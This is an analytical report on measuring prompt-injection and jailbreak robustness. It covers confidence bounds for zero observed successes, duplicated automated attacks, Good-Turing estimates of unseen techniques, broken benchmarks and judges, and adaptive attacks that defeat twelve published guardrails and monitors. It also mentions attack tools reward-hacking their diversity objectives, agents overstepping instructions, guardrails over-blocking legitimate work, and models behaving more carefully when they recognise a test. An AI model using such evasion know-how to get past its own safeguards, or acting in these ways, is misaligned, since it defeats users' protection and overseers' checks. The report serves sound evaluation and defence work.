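Raising this to the 72nd power gives the chance that the whole test is clean, and the bound is the value of $\mu$ that makes that chance 5%. At $r=0.5$ the bound is 1.4%, so the shortcut's 2.3% was too pessimistic.

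The beta distribution is also an assumption. If a few scenarios succeed half the time and the rest never do, the correlation is again about 0.5, but the bound is 2.0%. Testers who don't know $r$ can report 4.1%. The average success rate per run can't be higher than the share of scenarios with at least one success, so no correlation between repeats can raise the bound above 4.1%.

Under this model, a new test would benefit more from extra scenarios than from extra repeats. At $r=0.5$, running each of the 72 scenarios a hundred times would lower the bound from 1.4% to 0.80%. Running 144 scenarios ten times each would lower it to 0.71%, with a fifth as many runs.

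This analysis assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent, but they may not be. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. If the 72 scenarios relied on 12 techniques, each of which either always worked or never did, the effective number of trials would be 12 and the bound would be 22%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of techniques.

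### Four prompts out of how many?

Kaur found a mismatch of units in the model card (a developer's technical summary of a model) for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported that four responses were more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the test covered 1,640 responses, which are what users receive. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Dividing the four flagged prompts by 1,640 would give the lowest rate in that range. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so the five responses to a prompt were clearly not independent.

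Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing one more number. This omission is common. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none reported with enough information to work out the correlation.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Correlation also inflates counts of successful attacks, which developers collect to train their guardrails. Researchers from three universities (Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden) illustrated this in November 2026 with a study of a system called PIPETTE. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool, PISmith, succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected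 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three attacks that neither copy had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In its worst result, the attacker took over 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the copy trained on the smaller collection.

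According to the team, once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task, so the model sees thousands of rewordings of a few attacks. Each tool has a built-in safeguard against such repetition, but it only compares how the attacks are worded. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attack models "reward-hack" such objectives, meaning that they score well on the measure without becoming more varied. Zorz mentions changes in capitalization and added irrelevant text. By the team's own measure, both collections gained little variety after the early part of training.

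This is a plausible explanation, but the study is weak evidence for it. With 40 tasks, the exact 95% intervals overlap, running from 31% to 64% for the larger collection and from 15% to 44% for the smaller. The researchers also chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model, so the result is a stress test on known weak spots. They saw the same pattern in three of the four set-ups they tried, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. However, the two tools differ in more than the variety of their attacks, and the researchers attribute the pattern only partly to repetition.

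*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion. After machine-generated attacks that clustered on two templates were added to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

PIPETTE, from the Waterloo team, tries to remedy this by grouping working attacks by technique and giving the attack tool a bonus for each success with a technique not yet in the collection. The system then trains the agent to compare every action with the user's request before carrying it out. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, fixed attacks against the two small models trained this way succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 vulnerable tasks (10%) against the three models that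 faced them. With no attacks, the retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of tasks, against 61.86% for the original, so the agents hadn't become safe by refusing to work.

### Counting techniques

To count the techniques that succeeded, testers need a list of techniques and a rule for assigning attacks to them. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy called PIATLAS, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the planted text, regardless of its goal or where it appears. The version they use has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. They label each successful attack from its text after the test, ignoring what its maker intended, and report the share of techniques with at least one success.

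This share, which they call coverage, can be higher for an attack with a lower success rate. They cite results from another attack system, ASPIRE, in which a search that only exploited what had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

Damianakis and Psounis's own tool, AutoPI, writes an attack for every sub-technique and then reworks the ones that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the other attackers they ran exceeded 65%. The comparison favours AutoPI somewhat, since the same taxonomy guides the tool and scores it. They therefore added a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy. They also compared the tools at equal numbers of successes, because any collection of attacks will show more techniques as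 it grows.

A simpler rule removes most duplicates. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of a game in which players attack one another's defences, counts only the first successful hijack of a target by each family of attacks, so a thousand rewordings of one attack on the same target count once. Even with this rule, the study has 12,531 successes against 3,316 targets.

The answer also depends on how finely the testers divide the types. The automated red team in *AutoRedClaw* (2026) had used all 12 of its attack strategies within its first 500 successes, but the number of combinations of strategy and type of harm was still growing. Categories can also fail to distinguish between the attacks that a guardrail stops. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes a scheme that classified tests by the agent's tool use and output. A refused request produces neither, so 96% of the attack intents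 fell into a single category until the researchers added the user's messages to the scheme.

Coverage, as Damianakis and Psounis define it, is zero when a guardrail blocks every attack, so the useful figure is the number of techniques tried. They note that the usual agent benchmarks exercise only two to four of the six PIATLAS classes. Those benchmarks can't reveal weaknesses in the other classes, and an attacker needs only one weakness. But testing more techniques with the same number of runs leaves fewer runs for each. If testers divided 720 runs evenly among all 34 techniques, each would get about 21. Even if those runs were independent and all were blocked, the upper bound on any single technique's success rate would be about 13%.

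### Estimating what the testers haven't seen

Software testers have a method for judging whether a search is still finding new types. They use it with fuzzers, programs that try to crash another program by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. If many of the species collected have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

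The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number. The probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is roughly

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of types observed exactly once. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library and treated each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer hadn't caused a single crash, but a crash would also have been a new type, so the same figures limited the chance that the next input would cause one.

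A red team can do this calculation by hand. Suppose it has 200 successful attacks sorted by technique. If 20 techniques appear only once, the next success has about a 10% chance of using a new technique, so it is too early to stop testing. If only two appear once, the chance is about 1%. If no attack succeeds, the team can apply the formula to the techniques it tried, which shows whether it was still thinking of new ones when it stopped. Unlike Böhme's calculation, this doesn't put an upper bound on the chance of a successful attack, because a familiar technique might still work on the next attempt.

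The formula needs a small change if one attack can use several techniques, as many do. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input to a program reaches a long, unexplored stretch of code, and the number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual formula then gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper instead counts the inputs that reach at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. A red team would likewise count the attacks that use at least one technique seen in no other attack, and count each such attack once.

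### When the estimate fails

Good-Turing assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this assumption because they save the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, since the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the fuzzer saves more inputs. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop while the risk was still far too high, when reaching her target would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

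A related formula estimates the total number of types, including the unseen ones, by adding $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number found, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In Böhme's experiment, it gave a total of about 5,200 paths after one day, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues note in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026) that such estimates are generally too low. They have published a plan to test whether the estimates become reliable late in a campaign, once $f_1$ has fallen to the level of $f_2$.

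A strategic attacker is a harder case than a fuzzer that learns. Böhme's guarantees cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and a new attacker may work from a different set of ideas. For example, no count of rare types among the Trajectory Labs scenarios could have predicted Rehberger's attack. An attacker who knows what the testers tried can also deliberately choose something else, which makes the types that were rare or absent in the test the most likely to appear.

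A capable attacker with every technique available can still neglect one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to one family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. A low Good-Turing estimate is therefore a reason to hire a different red team rather than pay the same one to continue.

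## Checking that the attacks could succeed and were scored correctly

An attack may fail because the guardrail stopped it or because the test was broken, and the count is the same either way. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark in which 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. The test software planted an attack only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it gave no warning, ran the agent in a shared environment that held a single crude attack, and still counted the run as a trial.

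Testers can find most faults of this kind by following an attack through the test, from planting to scoring.

### Did the attack reach the agent?

The clearest sign that an attack never reached the agent is a log with no record of the agent opening the file, email or web page that held the attack. Another sign is a success rate that stays the same when testers swap in a very different attack.

Sometimes testers plant the attack correctly but the agent has no reason to read it. One task in WASP, a 2025 benchmark that attacks web agents through text planted on sites such as GitLab, is to comment "we are working on it" on a reported issue. An agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the right comment depends on whether the description mentions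 critical data loss.

Shaw's repaired test does not start if the attack's location doesn't exist or if the user's task never touches it. In this version, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B opened the hostile content in 41 of 43 attacks. When no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 6.7% if 43 attacks reach the model, but 53% if only four do.

### Could the agent have completed the harmful action?

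Agents can also look secure because they are incompetent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks in WASP partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the hijacked agents often lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task. WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence". It is a poor basis for a safety claim because the protection disappears when the developer installs a more capable model.

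If an agent fails easy, harmless tasks with the same tools, its failure to carry out an attack may only show that it can't use them. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks each. Three made valid tool calls on all ten, but Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made none because it wrote ordinary text instead of calling a tool. Shaw classes its resistance to attack as "unmeasurable rather than secure".

An attack can also fail because the environment makes it impossible, for example when the attacker's goal requires a tool the agent doesn't have or a database column that doesn't exist. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an oracle solver, a program that completes the task by a known route to prove that it can be done. A red team can write a similar script for each attacker's goal. If the script achieves the goal but the test doesn't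 record a success, the scenario is broken.

### Would the judge have noticed?

Shaw's audit also found a scoring rule that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use. But users' own tasks often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried the database for its user was scored as hijacked. On the same recordings, this rule gave a success rate of 21.7%, while a rule that checked what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published rate of 62.8% fell to zero after Shaw fixed both how the attacks were delivered and how they were scored.

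Those errors exaggerated the danger, but a judge that sees too little understates it. One of Shaw's 43 attacks on OpenAI's undefended GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded, and the agent told its user only that the requested task was done. A judge that read only the final reply would have recorded that attack as a failure.

Results should list partial successes in a separate column. An agent that abandons its user's task, starts on the attacker's and then runs out of steps has done no harm, but the guardrail didn't prevent the hijacking. When a test records no successes, evaluators should check the logs for near misses like this.

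Delayed harm is harder to catch. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 conversations, the automated pass/fail check found no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge was better at detecting faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It did worst when it had to compare several turns, for instance to work out which offer "confirm my order" referred to. An injection that takes effect several steps after the agent reads it would pose the same difficulty.

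In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring form had no category for them, and it filed 113 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use the form and depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. These were ordinary defects in one company's product, not attacks, so the numbers don't carry over to red-teaming. But a red-teaming judge can show the same symptom, describing problems in its written comments that its verdicts omit.

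Attacks can make responses harder for judges to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to jailbreak attempts and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about missed attacks.

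*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two ways a judge can count zero successful attacks when some succeeded. An attack that fools the agent may also fool the judge. And if the guardrail is a filter built on the same model as the judge, it blocks exactly the outputs the judge would have flagged, so the judge counts no successes even if harmful outputs get through.

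### Correcting a zero for missed successes

A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of successful attacks that it recognises. Its specificity, $c$, is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failed. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge will report a rate of

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Epidemiologists have used this relationship since 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. If there are no false alarms, $c$ is 1 and the equation reduces to $p = p_{\text{obs}}/s$. The upper bound on the true rate is therefore the upper bound on the observed rate divided by $s$.

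*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks spread over long conversations, gives a realistic value for an AI judge's sensitivity. People found violations in 122 of the responses they checked, and the judge missed 18 of those 122, so its sensitivity was about 85%. The next table applies this figure and two lower ones to the auto mode test. The values are only illustrations, because Anthropic has not published the sensitivity of the judge in that test.

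| Judge's sensitivity | Bound from 720 independent runs | Bound from 72 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42% | 4.1% |
| 85%, as in *ATTCK-R* | 0.49% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.83% | 8.2% |
| 22%, as for one batch in Zhang and colleagues | 1.9% | 18% |

A fairly good judge barely changes the upper bound on the attack success rate, but uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity can matter more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity from human-labelled examples and includes that estimate's uncertainty in the final interval. When no successes are recorded, a simple, cautious method is to divide the 97.5% upper limit on the recorded success rate by the 97.5% lower limit on sensitivity. If the judge missed 18 of 122 labelled successes, the lower limit on sensitivity is 77.7%, and the bound for 720 independent runs becomes 0.51% divided by 0.777, or 0.66%.

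The correction doesn't work if the judge might miss every attack of the kind being tested. The automated check on the coffee agent caught none of 23 confirmed defects. Because its sensitivity could be zero, no number of clean trials puts a bound on the true rate.

The judge in *ATTCK-R* flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses. At that rate, it would raise about 69 false alarms in 720 failed attacks, so a count of zero successes suggests that the test used a much stricter rule or that people reviewed the flags. Either can also discard real successes, so testers should measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including any human review. When successes are rare, inserting runs in which a script has carried out the attacker's goal works better than reading a random sample of the failures. If the procedure catches all of 59 inserted runs, its sensitivity to successes of that kind is at least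 95%, with 95% confidence.

### Did the guardrail also block legitimate work?

A guardrail that refuses every request will stop every attack. To detect this, testers need to compare how many user tasks the agent completes with and without the guardrail, both when it is under attack and when it isn't.

*CT0* (2026), a report on a family of AI models for cybersecurity, gives results for two fixed attacks on each of 32 AgentDojo tasks. A filter that searched for fixed text patterns blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the filter. Another guardrail let two attacks through, but it reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack only from 23 to 22. Most users would be better off with this guardrail than with the filter.

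In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) added attacks to τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and used it to test an injection detector. The detector reduced the attack success rate from 56% to zero, but it also stopped the agent from doing most of its work. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 7% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 52% without it.

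When an agent completes fewer tasks, the guardrail isn't always the cause. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the agent appeared to reject legitimate work even with no guardrail installed, because files were missing. Shaw's finding that an AI judge used as a guardrail "over-blocks" also has to be checked against the agent's failures without the guardrail. The agent failed 11.5% of harmless tasks with the guardrail and 7.7% without it, a difference of only two tasks out of 52. The guardrail also blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls, which is better evidence for the finding because it measures blocking more directly.

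Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure can't show that, because it doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. Anthropic also found that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is better evidence that the guardrail doesn't severely hinder work, although keen users may have been the first to switch it on. In the announcement, Anthropic does not report how many of the users' tasks the agents completed in the Trajectory Labs test.

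### Errors in the standard benchmarks

Many published results depend on a few public benchmarks, so an error in one of them can affect dozens of papers. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the best known, with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and acknowledges that its attacks are relatively simple.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. The agent then failed the task even if it ignored the attack. In another task, the agent had to send someone a summary, and the benchmark checked that the recipient had exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and one additional message failed. Fixing such errors raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

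They found a larger error in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools. The benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. Once the agent could choose freely, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent does useful work, so a guardrail that disabled the agent would get a perfect score.

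A low success count can also reflect weak attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that rewrites everything an agent's tools return, leaving out suspicious instructions. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to zero. But seven fixed templates that disguised the attack as harmless background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases in one part of the benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks that measure what agents can do. They used a checklist covering whether only a capable agent can succeed at the task and whether the scoring recognises success correctly. Seven benchmarks had flaws on the first point, and seven on the second. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed them because some requests were impossible and the correct outcome was an unchanged database.

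They also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One of its checks looked for a particular command in a database log, and agents could pass by writing the command where it would never run. That flaw alone inflated the results by 32.5%.

Most of the documented scoring errors exaggerate what agents or attackers achieved. That may be because researchers investigate alarming results more often than welcome ones, so it doesn't make a count of zero successful attacks more trustworthy.

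### Positive controls and discrimination

A positive control checks whether a test can detect a vulnerability. The red team runs the same attacks against a system known to be vulnerable, such as the same agent without its guardrail. If the attacks fail there too, their failure against the guarded agent is weak evidence that the guardrail works.

Kaur expresses this with two probabilities: $q_1$, the chance that an attack succeeds against a weak guardrail, and $q_0$, the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. The discrimination of the attack is

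$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|,$$

measured in bits. A failed attack worth one bit halves the odds that the guardrail is weak. The failed campaign in Kaur's earlier illustration, with rates of 90% and 10%, is worth 3.17 bits. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign is worth nothing, because the attackers would usually beat either guardrail and their failure this time was bad luck. Five failed campaigns with rates of 90% and 85% carry only 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above. Attacks that almost never succeed against anything are equally uninformative.

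Readers can't learn any of this from the attack success rate alone. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none publish how often their attacks succeed against those models.

Fixed attacks also lose their value as controls when models improve. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a guardrail for browser agents, found that WASP's attacks had become too weak to test the guardrail. It instead used 12 new scripts, one for each of WASP's goals on GitLab, that carried out the attacker's actions directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. This tests the guardrail separately from the agent's own resistance. However, each script follows one route, and a hijacked agent might look for another when blocked.

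Positive controls can mislead if the model under test recognises the test and behaves more carefully than it would in real use. Kaur points out that $q_1$, measured on a control model, would then overstate how informative the attacks were. More trials wouldn't help much, because the same caution would affect all of them. Signs of this problem include reasoning that mentions a test, and a success rate that rises when the testers make a scenario more realistic. WASP's planted issues were originally titled "A note from a gentleman thief", which doesn't look like normal office work. The stricter WASP task also replaced this title with ones that matched the issues.

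### What the 720 failed attempts show about auto mode

As a control, Trajectory Labs repeated the attacks with Claude Code in a mode that carries out the agent's actions without asking for approval, and with no additional safeguards. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Even a perfect guardrail could therefore have prevented only about two successful attacks. At a success rate of 0.09%, 720 independent attempts all fail about 52% of the time, so a useless guardrail could easily have produced the same clean record. The zero for each model provides slightly less than one bit of evidence that auto mode stops such attacks rather than doing nothing. Pooling the models doesn't settle the question, because if auto mode made no difference, both successes would still occur in the runs without it one time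 in four.

The success count of zero is still good evidence about the model and guardrail together, which is what a user runs, but it is very weak evidence about what auto mode added.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a more useful control for the attacks. When it had full access in Codex, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded. This shows that at least some of the attacks could reach an agent and do damage, and that the judge could detect a success. With Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, successes fell to 42. The test therefore provides stronger evidence that OpenAI's guardrail stops attacks than that Anthropic's does, even though OpenAI's had the worse score.

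Anthropic's other figures for auto mode fill part of this gap because they measure a different quantity. The chance of harm from an injection has two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{agent attempts it}) \times P(\text{auto mode allows it} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

The Trajectory Labs test measured how often the model attempted a harmful action and the classifier missed it. Claude models rarely attempted the harmful action, so this rate was bound to be close to zero whether the classifier missed 1% or 90% of attempts. The tests that gave harmful actions directly to the classifier measured only its miss rate, which was 11% for the commands from the study of human reviewers and 7% for Apollo Research's attacks.

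Another comparison, which involved no attackers, covered real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those in auto mode, 2.4% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. These figures mainly concern agents that overstep their instructions. They leave out sessions that the safety systems failed to flag. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

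Multiplying 0.09% by 11% to estimate that about one injection in 10,000 will cause harm assumes that auto mode is as likely to block an action chosen by an attacker as one chosen for a study. Attackers, however, can look for actions that the classifier labels routine. Rehberger's attack succeeded in ten of fifteen runs. Even if the agent attempted the harmful action in all fifteen, auto mode must have allowed it in at least two thirds of those attempts.

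## Testing with attackers who adapt to the guardrail

The confidence bounds discussed so far apply to the average success rate of attacks like those in the test, but an attacker needs only one attack that works.

### The average attack and the best attack

Suppose an attacker makes ten choices in writing an attack, each between two options, such as a long text or a short one. Suppose also that only one of the 1,024 possible attacks gets past the guardrail. Testers who try 100 attacks at random will see no successes about 90% of the time. Their 95% upper bound on the average success rate will then be 3%, which is correct because the true average is about 0.1%.

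An attacker who tries combinations blindly, without repeating any, will need about 512 attempts on average. But attackers often get feedback. A filter may return a suspicion score, or the agent may start on the harmful task before it stops. If attackers can tell whether each attempt came closer than the last, they can change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help. They will find the working attack within 11 attempts, one to start with and one for each choice. The guardrail and its average failure rate are the same in both cases.

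The best attack can also differ from one scenario to the next. Let $p_s(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds in scenario $s$. Then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_s\,\operatorname*{mean}_a\, p_s(a)\;\le\;\max_a\,\operatorname*{mean}_s\, p_s(a)\;\le\;\operatorname*{mean}_s\,\max_a\, p_s(a).$$

A static test estimates the average success rate of its attacks across all scenarios. That rate can be lower than the success rate of the best single attack used in every scenario, which can in turn be lower than the success rate of an attacker who finds the best attack for each scenario. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios and 1,000 attacks, and each attack always works in a different scenario and never in the others. The first two rates are then 0.1% and the third is 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting the third, because real attackers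 can choose their attack to suit the target.

The formula for zero successes still applies to an adaptive test if each search counts as one trial. It then gives an upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which the same search, with the same budget, would succeed. A better search could exceed that bound.

### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers first learned this lesson from programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that the program mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, a calculation that shows how changing each pixel would affect the program's error. The gradient serves the same purpose as the feedback in the example with ten choices.

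Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The inventors of each claimed that it would withstand attackers with full access to the system. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless to attackers, sometimes unintentionally, but the adversarial examples still existed. The researchers found ways to approximate the missing gradient and broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly. Their attacks on adversarial training, a defence that generates new attacks throughout training, sometimes succeeded, but not often enough to contradict its inventors' claims.

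In evaluation rules published a year later, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to design attacks against that particular defence. They consider a test with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". A defence must pass such a test, but passing is no reason to expect it to survive an attacker who has studied it.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 of these defences from leading conferences and broke every one. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the inventors had tried, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13. Readers therefore can't rely on the word "adaptive"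 in a report unless they know what the testers adapted.

Image researchers have a strong standard test to start from. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that automatically checks whether each has run for long enough. Testers of language models have nothing as reliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the way text responds to small changes. A tiny change to a pixel can have a tiny effect, but a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable one.

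### Twelve published guardrails under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, appeared in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It reports attacks on 12 published guardrails against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the guardrails' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

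All the attacks followed the same cycle: propose an attack, score the result, keep the promising candidates and revise them. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each guardrail. The first, a gradient method borrowed from image research, proved unreliable on text, and they used it on only one guardrail. The second was an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for attacks that scored well. This model had five tries per session, with feedback after each, and 32 sessions per target. The third, evolutionary search, kept a pool of attacks that a language model repeatedly rewrote, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

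The attackers had different levels of access. The gradient method needs access to the model's internal workings, and the reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. The evolutionary search had access to the confidence scores of the filters it targeted. Contestants had much less information. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers hid the model's name and didn't tell them whether a guardrail was present.

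The table gives the results of the strongest automated attack. The figures listed with a static rate come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the static attack was one of the benchmark's own templates. The agent in those tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model.

| Guardrail | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
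| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |
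| Protect AI | Filters text with a detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a secret task | – | Over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Data Sentinel's figure in the last column differs slightly from the others because it measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. The model did so about as accurately as one with no guardrail.

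A static test would have been enough to show that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor were weak, because they barely reduced the static attack's success rate on Gemini. PIGuard and MELON stopped the static attack every time but failed in most scenarios against the adaptive search, so they are more relevant to anyone interpreting a test in which no attack succeeded.

With no guardrail, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack in every scenario, but the search then succeeded in 75% of them. If the static test used the same 80 scenarios, its 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would have been 3.7%, about a twentieth of the search's success rate. That bound would be correct for the one template tested but almost useless for predicting what an attacker could do.

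Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing how the guardrail works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags a possible attack if the agent still takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues report that, in a test on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked. Most of the search's success therefore came from trying attacks on the live system and learning from the responses, which MELON's developers could not have prevented by keeping its design secret.

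### What the human contest adds

In the contest, only 0.4% of contestants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode when MELON was in use, compared with 11.1% without it. That average is excellent, but the guardrail still failed because contestants found successful attacks that anyone could then have reused.

However, these per-submission rates are a poor way to compare guardrails. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate rose from 28.8% without Spotlighting to 43.7% with it, but Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. The organisers gave more points for shorter attacks, so a contestant who had found one that worked had reason to submit trimmed versions of it, which raised the rate.

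At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred people against one run of the search. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The results are good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated search misses, but weak evidence that a typical expert beats the search.

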